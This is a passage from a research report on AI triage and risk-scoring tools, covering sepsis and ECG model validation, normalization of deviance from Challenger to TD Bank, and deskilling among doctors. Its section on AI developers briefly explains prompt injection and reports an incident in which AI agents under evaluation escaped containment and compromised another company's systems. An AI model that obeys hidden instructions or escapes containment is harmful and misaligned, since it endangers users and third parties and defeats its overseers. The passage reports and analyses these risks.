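| Before staff ordered any related test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The related orders were for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures and lactate tests. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. A test that uses only scores from before that point therefore still includes many from after doctors suspected sepsis. Once the researchers removed those scores, the model did no better than chance.

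One explanation is that the model based its predictions partly on the doctors' own actions. Its inputs included antibiotic orders. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suggests in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

The model also had less information early in a stay. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders by the time of the first related order, compared with 79 by the time they met the criteria. To separate the two explanations, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores and patient history but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. That is more than half of the Epic model's drop of 0.15, so the lack of early data may explain much of the Epic model's decline. The study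 covers one hospital, but it suggests that the 79% sensitivity over the whole stay greatly overstates how many patients the model found before their doctors did.

This dependence could become dangerous if staff also relied on the model. Doctors who were reassured by a low score might delay ordering tests, and the model would then lack the orders that would have raised the score.

Version 2 seems to have reduced the problem, since its correct alerts in the validation by Wong and colleagues usually came before clinicians first suspected sepsis. But its inputs still include medication and procedures, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, so what staff do can still affect the score.

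The way researchers count scores can also make this version look more accurate than it is. When Tuttle and colleagues used each patient's highest score before sepsis, its AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.62 when they judged each prediction separately. Precision for individual predictions was only 4%. A hospital that reports only the per-patient figures may overestimate how useful each alert is.

### When the untested patients are different

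Hospitals often check a model on patients who had a definitive test, because only those patients have a reliable diagnosis. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found that this can be badly misleading. They studied acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Doctors confirm it by threading a catheter into the heart's arteries, which they do only for patients they already have reason to worry about.

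The researchers trained three models on electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity, from catheterized emergency patients at one hospital. The models were trained to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. They worked fairly well among catheterized patients, with AUROCs of 0.740 to 0.770. The researchers then used the models' scores to predict major cardiac events within 30 days among patients who had neither catheterization nor a stress test. The AUROCs were 0.381 to 0.478, worse than guessing, so patients in this group with higher scores tended to be at lower risk of these events.

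Doctors' choices about whom to test can produce this reversal. Some forms of the syndrome leave the ECG normal, and doctors usually test a patient with a normal ECG only if something else worries them, such as the symptoms or a blood test.

Suppose 1,000 patients have normal ECGs and 50 of them are ill. Doctors test 45 of the ill patients because of their symptoms, along with 95 of the 950 healthy ones. Another 1,000 patients have abnormal ECGs, and 250 of them are ill. Doctors test 90% of both the ill and the healthy patients in this group.

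| | Ill among tested patients | Ill among untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Normal ECG | 32% | 0.6% |
| Abnormal ECG | 25% | 25% |

A model trained only on the ECGs of tested patients will correctly learn that a normal ECG means higher risk in that group, even though it means lower risk among untested patients.

Further tests support this explanation. The researchers trained other models on patients in Chongqing, China, who had all undergone catheterization. Three models learned to detect types of heart attack that often show up on an ECG, and their AUROCs for cardiac events among the untested American patients ranged from 0.680 to 0.709. A fourth learned to detect unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, and its AUROC was 0.310. Hospitals may therefore be able to avoid the worst errors by training a model only on conditions that its inputs can reveal.

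The comparison is imperfect because the researchers had to use different outcomes for tested and untested patients. A cardiac event within 30 days doesn't prove that doctors missed a blocked artery, and some missed blockages cause no event in that time. Still, a hospital that checked the first three models only on catheterized patients would have had no warning that their rankings could be reversed for everyone else.

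### Misses that come to light by themselves

The problem is milder when a missed case causes harm that the organization will notice anyway. In the ECG study, 12.7% of visits by untested patients were followed by a major cardiac event within 30 days. A hospital that linked its triage records to later admissions and deaths could find many of these events within weeks, though it would still have to work out which ones an earlier test might have prevented.

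Doctors can also recognize sepsis without an alert. In the two Houston emergency departments, Ostermayer and colleagues counted 2,253 visits with sepsis and an alert, and 3,180 with sepsis but no alert. Because doctors had recognized and treated the patients without alerts, the hospitals could calculate that only 41% of the visits with sepsis had produced an alert. Like the four-system validation, the study left out untreated cases, so its figures still excluded patients whom both the software and the doctors missed.

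Other harms take longer to appear. An interval cancer may not surface until shortly before the next screening appointment, and the child-welfare study followed children for two years. A security breach has no fixed period in which it surfaces. Outsiders alerted NCSA to some attacks, but an intruder who does no visible damage may never be discovered. People can complain about a mistake only if they know the organization made one.

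Delay and incomplete discovery can hide most of a decline in sensitivity. Suppose that in the running example misses rise steadily from 20 to 80 a month over the year, and a quarter of them are discovered six months later. In the twelfth month, the organization learns of about 12 misses from the sixth month, when it missed 50. Adding those 12 to the 150 serious cases it confirmed in the sixth month gives an apparent sensitivity of 92%, when the true figure was 75%. By then the system is missing 80 cases a month. Late discoveries have more than doubled from about five a month, but the organization can use this as a warning only if it counts them and can tell the increase from chance.

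Independent reports can also weaken the retraining loop. In the policing model, Ensign and colleagues let residents report crimes whether or not an officer was present. The neighbourhood with the 10% crime rate should receive 47.6% of patrols. By their formula, it receives 46.4% if reports carry half the weight in the data, 37.6% if they carry a tenth, and 9% if they carry a hundredth. Reports never remove the distortion completely, but a fairly modest share prevents most of it.

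That calculation assumes that residents of both neighbourhoods are equally likely to report a crime. If people in one of them distrust the police and rarely call, the software will rate their neighbourhood as safer than it is. Complaints to a hospital or public agency have the same weakness, because the people the system overlooks may also be the least likely to complain.

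## How does a lower standard of performance come to seem normal?

Even an organization that learns about its missed cases may decide to accept them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how this happens in a 1996 book about the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and coined the term "normalization of deviance" for it. A group notices a departure from its own standard, reviews the evidence and formally accepts the risk. If no disaster follows, the accepted departure becomes the standard for judging the next one.

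### Challenger, flight by flight

Two solid-fuel boosters, each assembled from segments, helped launch the shuttle. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup, and putty shielded them from the burning fuel. Neither NASA nor the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected hot gas to touch the rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced how that expectation changed.

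The first warning came in a 1977 test, before any shuttle had flown. Pressure pushed the metal parts of a joint apart when it should have pressed them together, which loosened the seal. Engineers at NASA's Marshall center, which managed the boosters, called the design unacceptable. Thiokol disputed how serious the problem was, and the basic design did not change.

| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | Why flights continued |
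|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring | The damage did not come up at the next flight's readiness review |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | The calculated maximum, 0.090 inches, was less than a ring had survived in a test |
| January 1985 | Gas had passed a primary ring and heated its backup | Exposure was brief and there was a second ring |
| April 1985 | A primary ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup was eroded too | Engineers blamed a weak leak test and strengthened it |

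Most of these decisions were based on some analysis. In 1984, Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring, and a ring missing 0.095 inches had held in the laboratory, which left a margin of about 5%. But the calculation assumed that the ring had sealed first. When one failed to seal in April 1985, it lost nearly twice the calculated maximum.

The January 1985 reasoning was weak in a different way, because officials were still counting on the backup ring to seal. In December 1982, NASA had reclassified the joint as one whose failure could destroy the shuttle, because tests showed that the ring might not seal.

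The stronger leak test could also expose the rings to hot gas, because its higher air pressure blew holes in the putty. As the test pressure on the nozzle joints rose from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage or leakage there rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%. Engineers knew about this effect but wanted to be sure that each joint passed the test.

After the April 1985 flight, Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, placed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every flight that followed. He agreed when a commissioner suggested to him that the limits for flight had risen along with the damage. In December, Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for more than six months. Thiokol asked to close the problem behind the constraint while still looking for a solution. Brian Russell, the engineer who wrote the internal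 request, said he did so "because I was asked to do it." Staff marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986, which Mulloy later called an error. As a result, the constraint did not come up at *Challenger*'s readiness review.

On the night before *Challenger*'s launch on 28 January, Thiokol engineers argued against flying in the cold. Managers looked at the temperatures of earlier flights with ring damage, which ranged from 53 to 75°F, and saw no pattern. They had left out most of the evidence by looking only at flights with problems. The commission later added the flights without damage. The joints between segments had been damaged on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer, and on all 4 flights at 63°F or colder. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four cold ones is about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the strength of the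 evidence, because the commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data. *Challenger*'s joints were at about 31°F when it took off. It broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven astronauts.

### Why Vaughan does not call it misconduct

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette, in which each survival encourages another try. Vaughan rejected the comparison. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her as writing that engineering analysis and the success of later missions had convinced people that it was safe to fly. She told Times Higher Education that behaviour outsiders see as deviant can become normal to people inside an organization.

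In *System Effects*, Vaughan describes three ways warnings about the shuttle lost their force. Some were mixed, because an undamaged flight might follow a damaged one, which suggested that engineers had solved the problem. Others were weak, because they came from circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur, such as the extreme cold of January 1985. And some became routine, happening so often that they looked normal on a shuttle that had anomalies on every mission.

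Schedule pressure made it hard to justify a long investigation of an ambiguous problem. NASA halted flights for clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, but kept flying with problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Staff felt reassured because they had followed all the rules.

This separates normalization from misconduct, in which people knowingly break a rule. Punishing rule-breakers would do little to prevent a disaster that resulted from decisions made in approved reviews. But the distinction isn't perfectly clear in this case, because NASA's rules required Marshall to report a launch constraint to the next level of management, and the commission found that this did not happen.

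Vaughan and the commission also differ on who knew about the O-ring problem. Vaughan writes that everyone at the agency knew about it and its history. The commission concluded that those who decided to launch did not know the problem's recent history, or that Thiokol's engineers still objected after their managers had changed position. There is evidence for both views. Headquarters received a detailed briefing on ring damage in August 1985. But an 18-page analysis from that February, which raised cold weather as a concern, had shrunk to one page that did not mention temperature by the time it reached the top review.

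Senior people depend on specialists for analysis, and each level passes on its conclusions with fewer of the doubts. Vaughan calls this loss of information "structural secrecy", and it can happen without anyone hiding anything.

### Pressure towards the boundary

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, gave a more general account in 1997. He pictured work inside three boundaries. The organization goes broke beyond the first, staff have more work than they can bear beyond the second, and accidents happen beyond the third. Managers try to cut costs and staff try to save effort, which tends to push work towards the third boundary. People feel the first two every day but may discover the third only by crossing it. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues add in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (2023) that Rasmussen warned against mistaking reliability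 for safety.

Sidney Dekker, another safety researcher, calls the gradual version of this process "drift into failure". According to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026), his central point is that each small adaptation makes the next one easier to justify. The paper's example is the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX. Boeing designed it for rare situations, then gradually gave it more authority and made it depend on a single sensor. Each change was assessed as acceptable. Two crashes followed, in 2018 and 2019.

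*Examining the asymptote in safety progress* (Dekker and Pitzer, 2015) describes industries that judge safety by the absence of bad events. Their safety records eventually stop improving, and large fatal accidents sometimes take them by surprise.

In the running example, a series of reasonable steps can add up to a large loss in performance. Suppose a manager may raise the threshold each quarter if the change loses no more than 5% of the serious cases the system currently catches. Staff can easily measure this loss in advance because they have already examined the cases that the new threshold would drop. If each change loses the full 5%, the number of serious cases caught each month falls from 180 to 171 after the first change and to about 162 after the second. After eight changes it is about 119, and sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 60%.

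Every change passed the test, but the second would have failed if the manager had compared each result with the original 180. The manager could make that comparison only if someone had kept the old figures.

Vaughan's theory would attribute this decline to people explaining away the warnings they see, while in Rasmussen's, ordinary pressure can push an organization past the boundary of acceptable performance without any warning. The difference matters for triage because a missed case may never produce a warning.

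### What 33 studies of risky industries found

Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases in February 2021 for research on normalization of deviance in industries where mistakes can injure or kill. Of the 147 results left after removing duplicates, 33 met their criteria. Fourteen were about healthcare, nine about energy and process industries such as chemicals, and ten about other fields, including rail, aviation and firefighting.

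The reviewers grouped the contributing factors into seven themes:

- acceptance of risk
- pressure to produce
- badly designed procedures or workplaces
- leadership
- culture
- a lack of negative consequences
- the response to early warnings

All seven appeared across the main sectors, but with different emphasis. Production pressure came up in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers. People becoming used to risk came up in only three of those papers, compared with eight of the nine energy and process papers.

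Some of the examples are close to triage. On certain rail journeys, drivers routinely pass one cautionary signal after another without reaching a clear one, and the signals have lost much of their meaning. Hospital staff may disconnect a patient's monitors before the patient is fully awake, to free the operating room sooner. Several papers also warn that a new protective measure can make people feel safe enough to relax older precautions. After a hospital installs sepsis alerts, for example, nurses could start to check unflagged patients less often.

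Heimann (2005) describes a cycle in which an organization begins cautiously and has few accidents. Managers then focus on the cost of unnecessary precautions and remove some of them. If nothing goes wrong, they remove more, until there is a major failure. In triage, the unnecessary precautions would be false alarms, and managers would remove them by raising the threshold.

The review is better evidence of how researchers use the idea than of how often the process occurs. Its search terms were "normalization of deviance" and "risk normalization", so nearly every paper it included was likely to report some normalization. Roughly two-thirds of the studies relied on secondary data, and many of the rest were case studies. A single researcher coded the texts, and nobody had yet tested the resulting framework. Barkett and colleagues cite the review as consistent evidence of these dynamics in every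 sector examined, but a search of this kind cannot establish that.

### Could triage software create the same conditions?

The argument that it could has four steps, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

First, a threshold makes tolerance automatic, because it sets aside every case below it without another decision. Mulloy, by contrast, had to waive the launch constraint before each flight, and each waiver gave someone a chance to object. The evidence for this step is good. Houston Methodist's lower breathing limit and SigmaHQ's accumulated exclusions both keep applying without a new decision each time. Many of those changes were probably sensible, so they show that tolerance accumulates in software, but not that it does harm.

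Second, people can mistake a queue with few alerts for a sign of safety. The mammogram readers in Alberdi's experiment seem to have taken the absence of marks as reassurance, but they were judging individual films. Managers could plausibly draw the same conclusion from a month with few alerts, but the experiment did not test this.

Third, the people who set the threshold do not see the cases below it. Shuttle engineers could usually take the recovered boosters apart and measure the damage, but the boosters from the fourth flight were lost at sea, so nobody could inspect the rings. An organization that never checks its unflagged cases is in the same position every month. Automatic closure keeps people from seeing these cases, but organizations can reduce the problem by having analysts review a sample, as Sophos did.

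Fourth, the next change starts from the current setting. Staff who still have too many alerts ask for a higher threshold, the request is easy to grant because there is no known harm, and everyone gets used to the new level. This step has the weakest evidence. Hospitals and security teams do feel pressure to cut alerts, but the research on Houston Methodist, Sophos and SigmaHQ did not track a threshold through repeated changes while counting the serious cases missed.

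When a departure from a standard causes no visible harm, people may conclude that the standard was too strict, and sometimes they are right. If a hospital relaxes an alarm threshold and halves its false alarms, data showing that patients do equally well are much stronger evidence for the change than a lack of complaints.

### What TD Bank's monitoring left out

Banks in the United States must watch for signs of money laundering, and large ones use software to flag suspicious transactions. TD Bank pleaded guilty to criminal charges in October 2024. According to documents the US Justice Department released at the time, the bank's software did not cover most checks or any domestic automated clearinghouse payments, a common type of electronic transfer. From January 2018 to April 2024, the bank did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion.

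The rules the software did apply hardly changed between 2014 and late 2022, while the bank added new services such as Zelle, an instant-payment system. Coverage can therefore decline even if nobody changes a threshold, because the activity that needs monitoring has changed.

Regulators and the bank's own auditors had repeatedly raised concerns about the monitoring, but senior executives held to what the bank called a "flat cost paradigm", under which budgets were not supposed to grow from year to year. The failures came to light through criminal investigations, not voluntary reporting by the bank. The investigations found that three laundering networks had moved more than $670 million through its accounts between 2019 and 2023.

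This case supports the first step of the argument. A choice about what to monitor shaped billions of decisions for years, and even perfect review of the alerts would not have revealed what the software left out. The case is much weaker evidence that people sincerely come to see a lower standard as safe, because the gap was known, there were warnings, and cost was a major reason for leaving it open. That is closer to what Barkett and colleagues call the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers weigh the cost of compliance against the risk, than to Vaughan's account of *Challenger*. The software also applied fixed rules, so the case provides little evidence about whether a learning system would drift by itself.

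### Lowering a standard in public

The US National Vulnerability Database handled a similar shortage of capacity differently. It lists publicly known security flaws in software, and its staff add details such as severity scores and affected products, which security teams use to decide what to fix first. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the database, had aimed to analyse every entry. NIST (2026) announced that from 15 April it would analyse only those that met certain criteria.

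NIST explained that submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025, and were nearly a third higher in early 2026 than a year before. Its staff analysed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still could not keep up. Entries that don't meet the criteria stay in the database with the label "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment". NIST acknowledged that the criteria may miss some high-impact flaws, and gave an email address for requesting analysis of a particular entry.

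This is still a lower standard, and NIST, like NASA, changed its standard to fit what was already happening. A large backlog had existed since early 2024, and the announcement moved most of it into a "Not Scheduled" category. But anyone using the database can now see which entries lack analysis and look for the details elsewhere.

The email route mainly helps people who already suspect that a flaw matters. Someone who has never heard of the flaw won't ask, and NIST promises to act on requests only "as resources allow". Busy security teams may also read "lowest priority" as "low severity", although NIST warned in its announcement that such flaws may have a significant impact on the systems they affect.

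### Do AI developers show the pattern?

Some writers argue that companies building AI systems are now normalizing deviance. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, recommends an essay of the same name by the security researcher Johann Rehberger about prompt injection. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in text that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows them. Willison had long worried that nobody would take the problem seriously until it caused conspicuous economic harm. Rehberger argues that when organizations relax their safety standards without suffering harm, the relaxed attitude becomes part of their culture.

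This fits Vaughan's account fairly well in one respect, because people know the danger and continue anyway. But continued use of a risky product does not by itself show that standards have fallen. Companies may have accepted the risk from the start because the product was useful, or added other safeguards. Stronger evidence would be a company that once refused to give its AI agents access to private email because of prompt injection, then allowed it after a year without incidents, even though the weakness remained.

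Barkett and colleagues argue more broadly that four conditions that preceded past disasters all exist at leading AI companies. Competition creates pressure to release products quickly. Each release without a catastrophe makes stricter standards harder to defend. Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on releases. And companies write, carry out and enforce many of their own safety policies, much as Boeing employees did certification work for the US aviation regulator.

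There is stronger evidence that these conditions exist than that they have lowered any particular standard. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they have no "smoking gun". Safety researchers have resigned and companies have revised their policies, which could be signs of falling standards or of organizations learning under difficult conditions. Barkett and colleagues argue that awareness may not be enough, but people at AI companies do discuss these risks far more than NASA or Boeing staff did before their disasters.

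They also cite OpenAI's report on a July 2026 incident in which AI agents under evaluation escaped containment and compromised another company's systems. This was a containment failure, but it would count as normalization only if staff had noticed earlier, milder warnings and judged them acceptable, or at least not worth passing on.

Barkett and colleagues suggest a test. If companies are learning, changes to their safety policies should follow new information about safety. If they are normalizing deviance, changes should follow competitive events, such as a rival's release, and the rules should become more permissive over time. Old versions of many policies are public, so researchers could run this test now. The results might be hard to interpret, because a rival's release can also provide safety information, and a company may loosen a rule because better testing has shown it is unnecessary.

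AI is a new field, and Barkett and colleagues argue that it has no mature safety standard, so common practice becomes the baseline. This makes a poor baseline more likely. It also makes deviance harder to identify, because there are fewer established standards to compare practice with. The clearest possible cases of deviance are those in which a company published a commitment and later weakened it.

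### How much can the concept explain?

Knowing that an O-ring failed makes old memos about O-rings look like ignored warnings. The official who approved the 1983 waiver of NASA's backup requirement said that people had considered the booster one of the least worrying parts of the shuttle. To judge fairly whether the O-ring memos stood out at the time, investigators would have to count warnings about all the shuttle's parts, including those that never failed.

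Some of the people involved probably did recognize the danger of launching *Challenger*. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in writing that the joint could fail and kill people, and engineers could have found the temperature pattern before the launch. But the records can mislead. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan describes how her own mistakes led her to discover errors in the documents about *Challenger*, which changed her explanation of the accident.

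Researchers also tend to choose cases because they ended in disaster. *Challenger*, the 737 MAX and TD Bank can show how a process works, but not how often relaxed standards lead to harm. Many organizations may have relaxed similar standards without consequences and never been investigated. Barkett and colleagues accept this limit. Vaughan later studied air traffic control, which mostly works well, and describes the resulting book as her "negative case" (Vaughan 2024). A success is a valuable comparison, but estimating how often harm follows would require a sample of organizations chosen regardless of outcome.

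The most serious objection to the concept of normalized deviance is that it can fit almost any failure. It can explain an accident whether the organization had relaxed a rule, kept a rule that people ignored, or become used to having no rule. It therefore doesn't help anyone predict which organization is in trouble.

A stricter definition of the term would require that a standard already existed, that people knew they were departing from it, that they decided to accept the departure, and that they did so mainly because no harm had resulted. *Challenger* meets the first three conditions and partly meets the fourth, since engineers also relied on calculations and laboratory tests. The other three cases don't meet the fourth. Cost was a major reason at TD Bank, workload was the reason at the National Vulnerability Database, and Houston Methodist changed its limits because too many alerts needed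 no action. These three cases fit Rasmussen's account of pressure better than Vaughan's.

On this definition, an organization that has never stated a minimum sensitivity for its triage can't normalize deviance there, however many serious cases it misses, because it has no standard to depart from. It can still drift, and it will have more trouble noticing because there will be no month in which it breaks its own rule.

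## What do organizations and their staff stop learning?

Levitt and March argue that organizations learn by turning experience into routines. If so, organizations can learn very little from the cases that triage software sets aside. How much learning an organization loses depends on how much its staff learned from those cases before.

### Learning from events that almost never happen

*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organizations learn when they have little experience to draw on. A call center can try two scripts and compare the results within a week, but a hospital can't wait for enough deaths to compare two ways of storing medicines.

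March and colleagues describe two ways to learn from rare events. One is to experience the event more richly, so that investigators study an accident as a detailed story and don't just count it. The other is to simulate experience by working out what might have happened. Near misses are useful for this because most of the sequence occurred and people only have to imagine a worse ending. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, defines near accidents as events that cause no damage or injury but could have done so under slightly different circumstances.

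Near misses become more valuable as an industry gets safer. Flight Safety Foundation (2022) warns that airlines have few accidents left to study, and that "learning only from rare events means that learning only occurs rarely." Suppose a hospital averages one fatal mix-up of medicines every ten years and five near misses a year, and new packaging then doubles both rates. About 82% of years would still pass without a death, but near misses would rise to about ten a year.

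The example assumes that near misses and deaths have the same causes. Tamuz reports that engineers have long believed that only chance determines whether an event is a near miss or a death. Where that is wrong, a hospital could focus on preventing a kind of mix-up that would never have killed anyone.

People can also draw opposite lessons from a near miss, because it shows both that the danger is real and that the safeguards held. NASA's managers drew the second lesson from the O-rings. Airlines seem to do better. Research by Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that airlines learn from close calls but still need to improve (Claims Journal, *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed*, 2015). Pilots tend to learn from a close call by imagining how they could have reduced the danger, and they do less of this when they have to answer to superiors.

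Organizations may not have learned much from rare events even before they used AI to set priorities. According to *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events*, people tend to attribute such events to peculiar circumstances and fall back on what they already believed, so they rarely learn effectively from them. If so, prioritization software reduces learning from rare events less than the theory suggests.

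### What staff lose when unusual cases rank low

Software that scores cases on arrival may not be able to tell a near miss from a disaster, because the outcome is still unknown. It flags both, and the near miss is then recorded as a false alarm. In the running example, the stricter threshold reduced flagged cases from 1,000 to 400, and the non-serious ones among them from 820 to 260. If one in ten non-serious cases were near misses, and these dropped out at the same rate as the rest, staff would see 26 near misses a month instead of 82, while the dashboard would show 68% fewer false alarms. The actual drop in near misses is probably smaller, since they should score higher than most harmless cases.

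A model trained on past cases has little to compare an unfamiliar case with. A low score may mostly reflect this lack of evidence, and the case could still be dangerous.

Staff can also learn from cases that turn out to be harmless. An analyst who investigates an alert about a strange connection may find that a new backup program caused it, and learn which servers the program can reach. Software that closes the alert automatically is right to do so, but the analyst will know less about the network when an intruder uses the same route. Measures of sensitivity and precision do not capture this loss, because the system made no error.

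*Experiencing the Improbable* contrasts estimating the probability of rare events from how often they occur with making sense of each one as a unique event. A risk score fits the first approach well, but it doesn't explain a case that has no precedent.

### Fewer ways of doing the same work

In *Substituting Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Balasubramanian, Ye and Xu (2022) theorize that organizations that replace human decisions with machine learning will end up with less varied routines and less knowledge of why those routines work and when they apply. People develop different ways of handling a problem because they engage with their surroundings and reason about the problem's substance, whereas machine learning relies on formal statistical analysis. Losing this variety and knowledge could make an organization's learning more myopic, favoring what works here and now over what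 may matter elsewhere or later.

Variety among decision-makers can help an organization learn even if it doesn't improve the average decision. Suppose five cases of a new kind of fraud each go to a different analyst, and each analyst has an independent 20% chance of recognizing it. On average they catch one case, and the chance that at least one of them notices the fraud is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If a single model handles all five cases instead, with a 20% chance that its rules happen to fit this fraud, it catches either all five or none. The average is still one, but the chance that the organization discovers the fraud falls to 20%.

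The analysts' advantage depends on them having different blind spots, which is less likely if they trained together and follow the same checklist. It also depends on the analyst who notices the fraud telling the others. A model has an advantage here because one update changes how it treats every later case.

In a theory summarized by the University of Ottawa, Ioanna Constantiou, Mayur Joshi and Marta Stelmaszak argue that organizations may become more efficient and precise when they hand over scanning and interpreting their surroundings to AI software. But they warn that members of these organizations may then fail to notice that those surroundings have changed, or that the software is biased.

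Results from computer simulations are more mixed. In an agent-based simulation, researchers write rules for how simulated people and learning systems gain and share knowledge, then run the model under different conditions. Simulations of organizations that combine human and machine learning suggest that the machines reduce the need for people to explore new ideas, so exploring less could be a sensible way to save effort. In these simulations, people's adjustments to the machines mostly help, but under some conditions they help less or do harm.

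The simulations also suggest that relying on machine-made knowledge can help an organization learn when its environment is turbulent, which is perhaps surprising because a model trained on old data should do worst when conditions change. But the benefit depends on investing heavily in setting up the systems and coordinating them carefully with people. A security team that buys a ready-made filter because it is overwhelmed may not do either of these things.

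The prediction that routines will become less varied is plausible but largely untested. None of this work tested it by following real organizations over several years. The theories are arguments about what is likely to happen, and simulated workers learn only in the ways that researchers program.

### Practice with an aid, then without it

The effect on individuals is easier to study, because researchers can take the software away. *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support* (Bauer, Nofer and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment that did this with 291 people. Participants played 12 simulated markets, with five investment decisions in each. They were advised by four "experts" whose reliability followed a hidden pattern. One was right 80% of the time in a good economy, for example, but only half the time in a bad one. Participants earned more if they worked out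 the pattern, and they found out after every decision what the right choice had been.

The researchers randomly chose 149 participants to also see a model's predictions, which were right about 85% of the time. After six markets, the predictions disappeared without warning.

| Share of decisions that were correct | First six markets | Last six markets |
|---|---|---|
| Had the model's predictions at first | 71.7% | 61.9% |
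| Never had them | 60.2% | 65.1% |

Without the predictions, the people who had relied on them did 3.2 percentage points worse than those who had practised alone. They still did slightly better than the other group had in its first six markets, so they had probably learned something, though only about a third as much. Nobody knew the task beforehand, so the model slowed the learning of a new skill rather than eroding an existing one. How much worse people did depended on how blindly they had trusted the predictions.

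Over the whole experiment, the group with the model still made more correct decisions (66.8% compared with 62.7%). It gained 11.5 points while the predictions were available and lost 3.2 afterwards. At those rates, the early gain would disappear only after people had worked without the model for about 3.6 times as long as they had worked with it. The model was therefore worth having, unless the mistakes people made after losing it were much more serious than earlier ones.

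The experiment took about half an hour, so it can't show what happens over years. It may also understate the problem for triage, because participants with the model still saw the right answer after every decision. Triage staff rarely find out what happened in the cases the software set aside.

### Do experienced doctors lose skill?

Some of the best evidence from real work comes from colonoscopy. Doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as they look. The marks direct doctors' attention to what the software has found, as triage does, although there is no queue to sort. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

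Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one were 31% lower.

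But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening program on 1 January 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients may have differed in ways the adjustment did not capture, and busier doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel. Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, who also urged caution about blaming AI alone.

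The results with the software switched on are a further reason for doubt. In a separate randomized trial, the same device raised detection by about 20%. If only the doctors' unaided skill had declined, the detection rate with the software might have been about 34%. It was 25.3%, lower than the doctors had achieved without the software a few months earlier. They may have become less careful when using the software too, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

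The decline also seems to have been mainly in less dangerous growths. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and they found cancer in eight patients, compared with six before. The cancer counts are too small to rule out a change in cancer detection.

A Norwegian follow-up, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tested whether any loss lasts. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the software, while they used it and after the researchers removed it, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

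| Examinations with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group performed significantly better or worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval ran from a 24% fall in the odds of detection to a 12% rise. That makes a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate unlikely, though the Polish estimate is also uncertain. Part of the drop in Poland could also reflect a decline in finding very small polyps, which the Norwegian measure would not capture.

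Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so a loss of vigilance may fade once the software is gone. This is plausible, but it fits poorly with *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), a study of a Japanese center that had the software in half of its examination rooms for three years. Across 4,712 matched patients, detection without the software did not decline, and it improved among doctors who had started with high detection rates.

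Doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a modest loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, also points out that the research team included developers of the software.

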